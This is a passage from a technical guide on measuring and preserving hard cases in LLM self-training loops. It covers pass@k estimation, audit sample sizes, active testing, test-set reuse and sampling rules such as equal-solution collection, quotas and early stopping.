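pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed pass rate in the usual formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut is consistently biased low, while the first formula is unbiased. The size of the bias depends on the number of attempts, so a team that used the shortcut and changed that number could see a rise or fall that isn't real.

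Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A model that guessed evenly among them would have a pass@64 of 89%. The paper proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with more of the weight near τ = 0 as k grows.

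In their tests on five kinds of unfamiliar maths problem, plain GRPO raised average Cover@0.2, the share of problems solved at least 20% of the time, from 14.9% to 22.7%. But Cover@0.2 doesn't change when a problem's pass rate falls from 5% to zero, the kind of loss that the dispute over pass@k is about. An audit of hard cases needs a much lower threshold, set just above the rate that guessing would produce.

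### Comparing generated text with real text

Open-ended text may have no correct answers to count, so a team can measure recall instead. The usual procedure, described in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), takes equal numbers of real and generated texts and uses an embedding model to convert each into a point. *SOL* (2026) draws a circle around each generated point, reaching to its fourth-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real points inside at least one circle.

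A generated text far from all the others gets a very large circle, which may include many real texts unlike anything the model wrote. A related measure avoids this by drawing the circles around real texts and counting those that contain a generated one, but it is sensitive to the size of the circles. When *SOL* compared two ways of generating text, the better one led by 1.9 points with four neighbours but by only 0.25 with ten.

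These measures can also be plainly wrong. In tests on web text, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) found that precision, the measure of quality paired with recall, fell as models got larger, although larger models generally write better. If a group makes up 1% of the real texts, losing it completely lowers overall recall by at most one percentage point, so recall should also be reported for each group.

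Perplexity on the original corpus takes less compute to measure because it requires no generated text. It penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the corpus, and *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) explains that measures of this type reward recall. But perplexity is an average over all tokens. If a model with a perplexity of 10 makes every token in a 1% group ten times less likely, its perplexity rises only to 10.23. A slight improvement on the other 99% would cancel that out. Perplexity also doesn't reflect generation settings, such as beam search, that stop a model from producing text to which it still assigns some probability.

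### How many items an audit needs

Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems in a hard group, and a team wants to know if this falls to 7%. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons planning clinical studies, give this formula for the number of items in each measurement:

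n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a is 0.10, b is 0.07 and m is their average, 0.085. The calculation is

n = (0.7730 + 0.3316)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,356

With 300 items per measurement, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 26%. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many items.

All 1,356 items must come from the hard group. If one input in ten is hard, a simple random sample would need about 13,600 items to include that many. It takes less work to screen a large random sample with the reference model, keep a higher proportion of the hard items than of the others, and weight the groups back to their true shares when computing an overall average.

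The formula assumes new items for each measurement. Testing the same items every round usually takes fewer, because only the items whose results change matter. McNemar's formula covers this case, and medical researchers use it to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − f²)]² / f²

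The net fall, f, is still 0.03, and d is the share of items that change in either direction:

| Items lost | Items gained | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3% | 6.3% | 1,359 |
| 4% | 1% | 434 |
| 3% | 0% | 260 |

If the results in the two rounds were unrelated, reusing the items would save nothing, as the first row shows. The saving grows as the results become more stable.

Results based on a single attempt per question are unstable. On a problem with a 50% pass rate, two attempts by an unchanged model disagree half the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to which questions are in the test, and finds that the noise between attempts is usually larger when models are compared on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the gap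 to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Related items make an audit less precise than its item count suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. An audit with items that closely related would need roughly nine times as many to match the precision of one with independent items, so it should not count several variants of one problem as separate items.

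A team that checks four groups over ten rounds makes 40 comparisons, so at the 5% level it should expect about two false alarms even if nothing changes. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates sample sizes, including for items whose results are linked across models.

### Choosing which audit items to label

If each label takes an expert an hour, even 260 items take 260 hours. Active testing reduces that time by choosing which items to label. It then corrects for the choice with the weights of Farquhar and colleagues. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used a second model, the surrogate, to predict the tested model's loss on each item. Items with higher predicted losses were more likely to be selected, and every item had some minimum chance.

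On two sets of small images, this took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about half as many. But when the team used the tested model's own uncertainty instead of the surrogate, the estimates for one standard neural network were worse than with random sampling. A model's uncertainty can't be used to find the mistakes it makes confidently. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked better as a surrogate because it made different mistakes.

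A team also needs to know how far to trust a single estimate. Berrada and colleagues devised a way to calculate error margins from one run of active testing on a language model. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they are useful but a little too narrow.

The weights work less well when models write free-form answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weighted active testing didn't beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, the question is unlikely to be selected, but it gets a very large weight if it is.

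Their alternative has the surrogate answer each question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree. It then picks questions to label at random within each group, taking a somewhat larger share of the questions in groups with more disagreement. This took 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels estimated GPT-5.4's accuracy as precisely as 30 random ones.

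These savings apply to a model's overall average. A group that makes up 1% of the items may still get only one or two labels, so an audit of hard cases needs a separate labelling budget for each group.

### Reusing the audit set

An audit set gradually loses its value if its results influence the loop, though in theory the loss can be fast. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that a few well-chosen queries can be enough to overfit a test set substantially.

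In practice, benchmarks have held up better. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the paper attributes this to the images being slightly harder rather than to years of reusing the old tests. Accuracy gains on the old tests corresponded to larger gains on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites a similar result for handwritten digits.

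The ImageNet researchers used test scores to choose between models. A loop that generates training data from its audit failures uses far more information, because it trains on items similar to the specific ones that failed. The ImageNet results therefore don't show that such a loop is safe.

Even using only the group's score to choose data can mislead. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good data mixtures, each producing a model that solves 10% of hard problems, and tests the models on 400 such problems. If the models' successes are unrelated, the highest score would be about 12.8% by chance alone. That 2.8-point overestimate is nearly enough to hide a real fall from 10% to 7%.

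A team can keep two evaluation sets, one to steer the data-collection loop, like the frozen validation set for Xiaomi-OCR-0, and an audit set used only to measure the loop's results. Adding noise to the reported scores also helps, and in the worst case allows quadratically more queries before the results become unreliable. The team can also label a small fresh sample every few rounds. If the model does clearly better on the old audit items than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old items have probably leaked into the loop.

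## Sampling rules that keep hard cases in the data

An audit can show that a loop is losing hard cases, but keeping them requires a different selection rule. Rules are easy to compare on the three-group pool, where 60% of the problems are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Keeping only solved problems cut the hard share from 10% to 0.02% in three rounds.

### Equal attempts or equal solutions

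Suppose a model attempts every problem eight times and trains on all of its correct solutions. An easy problem supplies 7.2 of them on average and a hard one 0.8, so the hard tenth of the pool supplies only 1.4% of the training data. Other rules give hard problems a larger share:

| Rule | Attempts per problem | Solutions kept per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
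| Eight attempts, keep every correct solution | 8 | 5.6 | 77% | 21% | 1.4% |
| Eight attempts, keep one solution per solved problem | 8 | 0.96 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Sample until each problem has four correct solutions | 9.1 | 4 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Solutions in proportion to the failure rate | 16.9 | 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The second rule needs no extra attempts, but it discards more than four fifths of the correct solutions and still leaves 43% of the hard problems with no correct solution.

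Sampling until each problem has four correct solutions restores the hard group's full 10% share. A problem with pass rate p needs 4/p attempts on average, which is 4.4 for an easy problem, 8 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. The average across all problems is 9.1, not much higher than eight, but the hard problems use 44% of the attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 400 attempts, and if every hard problem had that pass rate, the average across all problems would be 45.

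### DART-Math

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the last two rules on real problems in *DART-Math*. They had noticed that MetaMathQA, a popular set of generated maths solutions, contained no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source. The hardest of the source's five difficulty levels had the most problems but received only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

The team had a 7-billion-parameter maths model solve the GSM8K and MATH training problems. For one dataset, it aimed for 40 correct solutions to every problem. For the other, it aimed for 192 solutions to the hardest problems and proportionally fewer to easier ones. The baseline was a dataset of the same size, about 590,000 solutions, built with equal attempts per problem. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

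| Model trained on the data | Equal attempts | Equal solutions | More solutions to harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

Both rules beat the baseline on every model, but the two models that were already good at maths gained only about a point. Tong and colleagues suggest that such models have little left to learn from these problems, so adding new problems would help more than adding solutions. On the easier GSM8K problems, the models trained with the rule that favours hard problems scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the baseline.

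The team also tried guaranteeing at least one solution per problem. This raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points when the dataset was small and the rule favouring hard problems would have left many easy ones without a solution. Adding the same guarantee to the equal-attempts baseline did little for accuracy on MATH. Hard problems seem to need more than one example, though one may be enough for an easy problem.

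The last few problems needed by far the most attempts. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem, more than 90% of the problems reached 40 correct solutions, which took about 5 million attempts in total. The rule favouring hard problems needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to reach the same share. Tong and colleagues continued until over 95% of the problems had reached their targets, which took about 150 million attempts and 160 GPU days. They think stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well.

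Their data came from a single round, and other developers could reuse it. A loop that builds new data must repeat this work every round.

### Reserving a share for the original mix

A minimum share protects hard cases more cheaply. Suppose half of every round's training data comes from the original mix and the other half from the previous round's survivors. The hard share is then

new hard share = ½ × 10% + ½ × (hard share among the survivors)

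The hard share falls to 5.7% in the first round and 5.4% in the second, then settles at about 5.3%. The first term alone keeps it at or above 5%. If only a tenth of the data came from the original mix, the hard share would settle at about 1.1%.

The reserved half must still match the original mix after filtering. If a team reserves half of the *attempts* for the original problems but keeps only correct solutions, hard problems will make up 1.4% of the reserved half too. The team needs either another source of solutions or enough attempts to solve the hard problems. Ding and colleagues used another source, restoring the original worked solutions to problems that a model had failed, and scores rose for every model.

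In the image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, a fixed share of real photos also kept the classes nearly even. But a minimum share doesn't restore the hard group to its full 10%.

### Quotas for groups

A quota directly sets a group's share of the data, for example by requiring that hard problems make up 10% of each round. There is reasonable evidence for quotas by class, since partly balancing the classes improved accuracy when Sorscher and colleagues pruned ImageNet. The quota has to apply to the finished data, because labelling can undo an earlier balance, as it did for WANLI.

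If nobody has labelled the groups, a team can cluster examples by their embeddings and give each cluster a quota. The evidence for this is less direct. In the hate-speech experiment by Silcock and Löwe, choosing comments unlike those already labelled found many more of the omitted groups than choosing comments the model was uncertain about. But clusters often reflect topic more than difficulty, so a quota for geometry could be filled with easy problems.

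Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped problems by difficulty instead. They tracked how often eight attempts at a problem included a success and sorted the problems into groups by this figure, updating the groups as the model improved. Groups with a higher average loss got more weight in training. Their formula for a group's share is

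share = (1 − γ) × (the group's weight / the sum of all weights) + γ / (number of groups)

The second term is a minimum share. With ten groups and a γ of 0.2, no group could fall below 2%.

In a small test on MATH, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with ordinary GRPO to 39.6%. A version that used fixed classes reached 37.7%. In the main experiments, pass@8 rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion parameters, and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

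The results are stronger evidence about weighting than about minimum shares, because the training update that Panaganti and colleagues describe uses the weights without the second term. Pass@8 is also a weak test of performance on the hardest problems, because all eight attempts will usually fail.

### A random share

Quotas protect only groups that somebody has defined. Reserving some of the budget for random examples gives every group a chance of being selected, including those on which the model is confidently wrong. In the hate-speech experiment, random selection did better than uncertainty sampling on the omitted groups.

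A small random sample will often miss a very rare group, so a team that knows about such a group should set a quota for it.

Random selection can also protect slow attempts at a problem. *DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stops some attempts that have run unusually long without reaching an answer, to save computation. Stopping all of them would remove the slowest problems from training and favour those the model can already solve, so the method lets a random fraction continue and uses importance weights to make up for the rest. The weights make the update noisier, but in the paper's experiments the noise measure never exceeded 1.5 times its normal level.

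### Dropping problems that are always or never solved

Many reinforcement learning pipelines discard problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since these give GRPO no gradient. They then draw other problems until the batch is full, a method known as dynamic sampling.

In the three-group pool, eight attempts produce both successes and failures on 57% of the easy problems, 99% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones. A batch made up only of these problems is therefore 49% easy, 43% medium and 8% hard. Ordinary GRPO gets its gradients from the same mix, so discarding problems whose attempts all succeed or all fail doesn't narrow the data. It only replaces them with problems that contribute gradients.

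Permanently discarding problems that the model fails on all eight attempts, however, would remove 43% of the hard problems in the first round. The model has a 10% chance of solving each of these problems on any attempt.

Some pipelines go further and favour problems with intermediate pass rates. Liang and colleagues kept new problems with pass rates between 25% and 75%. If the pass rates were accurate, that filter would leave only medium problems in this pool.

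### Spending attempts where results vary

Variance-based allocation gives more attempts to problems with less predictable results. If a model makes n attempts at a problem with pass rate p, the variance of its average score is p(1 − p)/n. For a fixed total number of attempts, the sum of these variances over all problems is lowest when each problem's n is proportional to the standard deviation of a single attempt, √(p(1 − p)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

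A group's part of the total effort is then proportional to its share of the pool times its standard deviation:

| Group | Share of pool | Standard deviation | Share of attempts | Attempts per problem, if the average is 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60% | 0.3 | 50% | 6.7 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 | 42% | 11.1 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.3 | 8% | 6.7 |

Hard problems get slightly fewer attempts than they would if every problem got eight. If their pass rate were 0.01, each would get only 2.3 attempts, and about 98% of them would go unsolved in any round. This rule makes training more efficient, but it doesn't protect hard cases.

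Hu and colleagues add an adjustment for cost:

attempts = standard deviation / √(λ × average length)

Here λ is set so that the total fits the budget, and the standard deviation is a running estimate of how much a problem's attempts differ in their effect on the model. Quadrupling the length of the answers halves the number of attempts. Hard problems often need long answers, so this adjustment tends to give them fewer attempts.

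Each problem gets a minimum number of attempts, which may be as low as one. The running estimate updates only with at least two completed attempts, so a problem that falls to one attempt could stay there.

The benchmark results are still good. These are for Qwen3-1.7B trained on MATH, where VIP is an earlier method that also varies the attempts per problem:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Speed relative to GRPO |
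| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 56.8 | 78.0 | 6.7 | 1 |
| VIP | 58.6 | 78.1 | 5.8 | 0.95 |
| DUET | 61.6 | 84.7 | 12.5 | 1.62 |
| DUET with half the attempts | 62.1 | 84.0 | 10.8 | 2.51 |

The gains were smaller for a Llama model, whose MATH-500 score rose from 44.4 to 45.6. Scores for whole benchmarks don't show whether the model also got better at the problems that received few attempts.

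*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same principle within a problem. A model that nearly always fails a problem from the start may have an even chance of solving it when given the first half of a solution. The method restarts the model from such points, choosing them by how often the model reaches them and how much the results vary. At first, the partial solutions come from a stronger model, much like the hints in self-training.

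Training used 1,000 problems that the model rarely solved. Llama-3.2-3B's average score over six maths benchmarks was 15.4 with GRPO and 19.1 with the new method. Restarting from random points in the stronger model's solutions gave 17.1, and moving attempts between whole problems without restarts gave 15.0. For very hard problems, the starting point seems to matter more than how the attempts are divided.

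These were single runs, and about two thirds of the Llama gain came from one benchmark, MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.2 before any training, 36.1 after training with GRPO, and 37.6 after training with the new method.

### Stopping after a few attempts

A team doesn't have to fix the number of attempts in advance. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, look at the results as they come in. Once a problem has one success and one failure, it is certain to give a gradient. If the first n of k attempts all have the same result, and every pass rate was equally likely at the start, the chance that the full group will be mixed is

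(k − n) / (k + 1)

With k = 8, this is 56% after three failures and 44% after four. The rule drops a problem when the figure falls below 45%, so it moves on to a new one after four identical results.

They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a single GPU. The table shows the smaller model's average over five maths benchmarks:

| Method | Average score | Attempts, in millions |
| --- | --- | --- |
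| Equal attempts | 46.5 | 0.15 |
| Predicting which problems will give mixed results | 53.1 | 0.15 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0 | 0.63 |
| Stopping early | 53.3 | 0.49 |
| Prediction and stopping early | 54.9 | 0.21 |

Stopping early used 22% fewer attempts than dynamic sampling and scored slightly lower. Combining it with prediction used 67% fewer and gave the best score. Prediction alone scored about as well as early stopping and used less than a third of the attempts, so most of the benefit came from choosing the problems well.

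Early stopping also reduces the share of hard problems in the batch, from 8% to 7% in the three-group pool. A hard problem in that pool has a 34% chance of giving a mixed result before the rule drops it, compared with 57% in a full group of eight.

### When a problem isn't worth more attempts

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that protecting harder problems by giving them more attempts can waste most of a small budget.

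The setting is one in which a team fixes the number of attempts for each problem beforehand and wants to solve as many problems as possible at least once. The chance that a problem's first success comes on attempt k + 1 is

p × (1 − p)^k

The best plan hands out attempts one at a time, always where this chance is highest. On the three-group pool it gives:

| Average budget per problem | Attempts at each easy problem | At each medium problem | At each hard problem |
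| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 38 |

With the small budget, the third attempt at a medium problem has a 12.5% chance of being its first success, compared with 10% for the first attempt at a hard problem, so the hard problems get no attempts. With the larger budget, the easy and medium problems are almost certain to be solved after a few attempts, so the hard problems get most of the remaining attempts.

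For a given budget, the best number of attempts per problem generally rises with difficulty up to a point and then falls, reaching zero for problems too hard to be worth trying. A larger budget moves the peak towards harder problems.

Bae tested published rules that give harder problems more attempts, using large collections of stored attempts and an average budget of 16. Every rule got the true pass rates, so bad difficulty estimates can't explain the results. The last column shows how much of the possible gain over equal attempts the best of these rules achieved:

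| Model and test | Average pass rate | Possible gain in problems solved | Part achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The budget multiplied by the average pass rate is a rough guide to how much of the possible gain the best rule will achieve. In these tests, it achieved at least half when the product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when the product was 1.5 or less. The three-group pool has a product of 5.6 with eight attempts, which is why extra attempts at its hard problems help.

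This plan counts every solved problem equally, but in a training loop, a model may learn more from its first solution to a hard problem than from solving another medium one. A team could therefore reasonably allocate more attempts to hard problems than the plan recommends. It still shouldn't use hundreds of attempts on problems with almost no chance of success while moderately hard ones go unsolved.

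### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Bae also studied another setting, in which a checker confirms each success and the solved problem then leaves the pool. The baseline gives every unsolved problem one more attempt before any gets another. No policy that lacked information about individual problems clearly beat this baseline in the tests.

With a related model's pass rates as a guide, Pythia-1.4B solved 27% of MATH problems, up from 14%. The gain shrank as the guide became less accurate. For the policy Bae recommends, it disappeared once the guide's correlation with the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

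Wrong acceptances nearly wiped out the gain too. In a separate set of simulations with the same model, the gain was 11.1 points with a perfect checker, 6.7 when the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 when it accepted 5%. Over 16 attempts at an impossible problem, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers has a 56% chance of accepting at least one. Impossible problems then leave the pool without anyone having to identify them. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did not do similar harm.

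The same errors would also undermine the rule of collecting four correct solutions per problem, mainly on hard problems. Suppose the pass rate is 0.01 and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Sampling would stop after about 67 attempts instead of 400, and on average fewer than one of the four accepted solutions would be correct. With the same checker and a pass rate of 0.9, only about one accepted solution in 180 would be wrong.

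Unit tests and proof checkers usually accept few enough wrong answers, but most of the reward models Bae tested accepted too many. On hard problems from a science benchmark, none of nine reward models separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

### Which problems to try again

A team that gives up on a problem in one round can return to it later, when the model has improved. Chen and colleagues, who found that some unsolvable problems become solvable early in training, show how much these problems matter for coverage. The effect on pass@256 of a small increase in a problem's pass rate is proportional to

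256 × (1 − p)^255

This is 198 at a pass rate of 0.1%, 20 at 1%, and almost zero at 10%. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem could add to coverage and shifts training towards the problems that could add the most. It improved average pass@k for a wide range of k.

A count of successes can't rank the problems that have none. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for differences in the failed attempts themselves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and noted which unsolved problems soon got a first success. From the model's uncertainty at each token, they estimated how many continuations it was seriously considering, then computed

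ratio = average over the first 20% of the attempt / average over the whole attempt

If the model chooses among three continuations early on but 1.5 on average, the ratio is 2. Failed attempts had higher ratios on problems the model was about to solve, possibly because a model that still varies how it begins is more likely to find the right start than one that always begins in the same wrong way.

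Zhu and colleagues used the ratio to decide how strongly to penalise each failed attempt, and pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. The tests are small, so these gains amount to about three problems on the first and two on the second. The researchers didn't test using the ratio to choose which problems to retry, though that would be easy to try.

Solved problems also need to be rechecked, because some stop being solvable as training continues. Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same checkpoint, giving each problem 64 attempts. In the first run, about 120 training problems became solvable and 116 stopped being solvable. In the second, 118 became solvable and 103 stopped. They call the first run better because it had more gains, but its net gain was smaller. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a problem with a constant 1% pass rate has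 a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

The best problems to try again are probably those that a related model sometimes solves. In Bae's tests, the pass rates of related models correlated with the target model's pass rates at 0.69 to 0.93. Asking a strong language model to judge difficulty from the problem text worked much less well for weak models, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 for the two Pythia models.

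The team can reserve a small number of attempts for the other abandoned problems. If a problem's pass rate has risen from zero to 5%, eight attempts have a 34% chance of solving it at least once, and eight attempts in each of five rounds have an 87% chance. If the attempts keep producing the same answer and the key marks it wrong, a person should check the key before the team makes more attempts.

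### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on why the data is narrowing:

| Cause of narrowing | Rule | Cost | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems supply most of the correct solutions | Collect the same number of correct solutions for every problem | About 4/p attempts for four solutions | Wrong answers fill the hard group if the checker is lenient |
| Each round builds on the last round's survivors | Reserve a share of the data for the original mix | Less room for new data | Cases missing from the original data stay missing |
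| The score favours some groups over others | Set a quota for each group | Group labels, and more generation or labelling for rare groups | Undefined groups get no protection, and a quota can fill with easy or mislabelled examples |
| The model is confidently wrong about a group | Select a share of the examples at random | Most of these labels go to ordinary cases | Small samples miss very rare groups |
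| The pipeline cuts off slow attempts | Let a random fraction finish and give them more weight | Longer generation and noisier updates | A very small fraction makes the weights too large |
| All attempts at a problem fail | Drop it for the round and retry it later | A small budget for retries | Impossible and mislabelled problems use up the retries |
| Attempts go to hopeless problems while solvable ones wait | Divide attempts by the chance of a first success | Pass rates from earlier runs or a related model | Poor estimates starve solvable problems |
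| Training keeps reinforcing problems the model already solves | Shift updates towards problems with few or no successes | Possibly slower gains in pass@1 | Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate |
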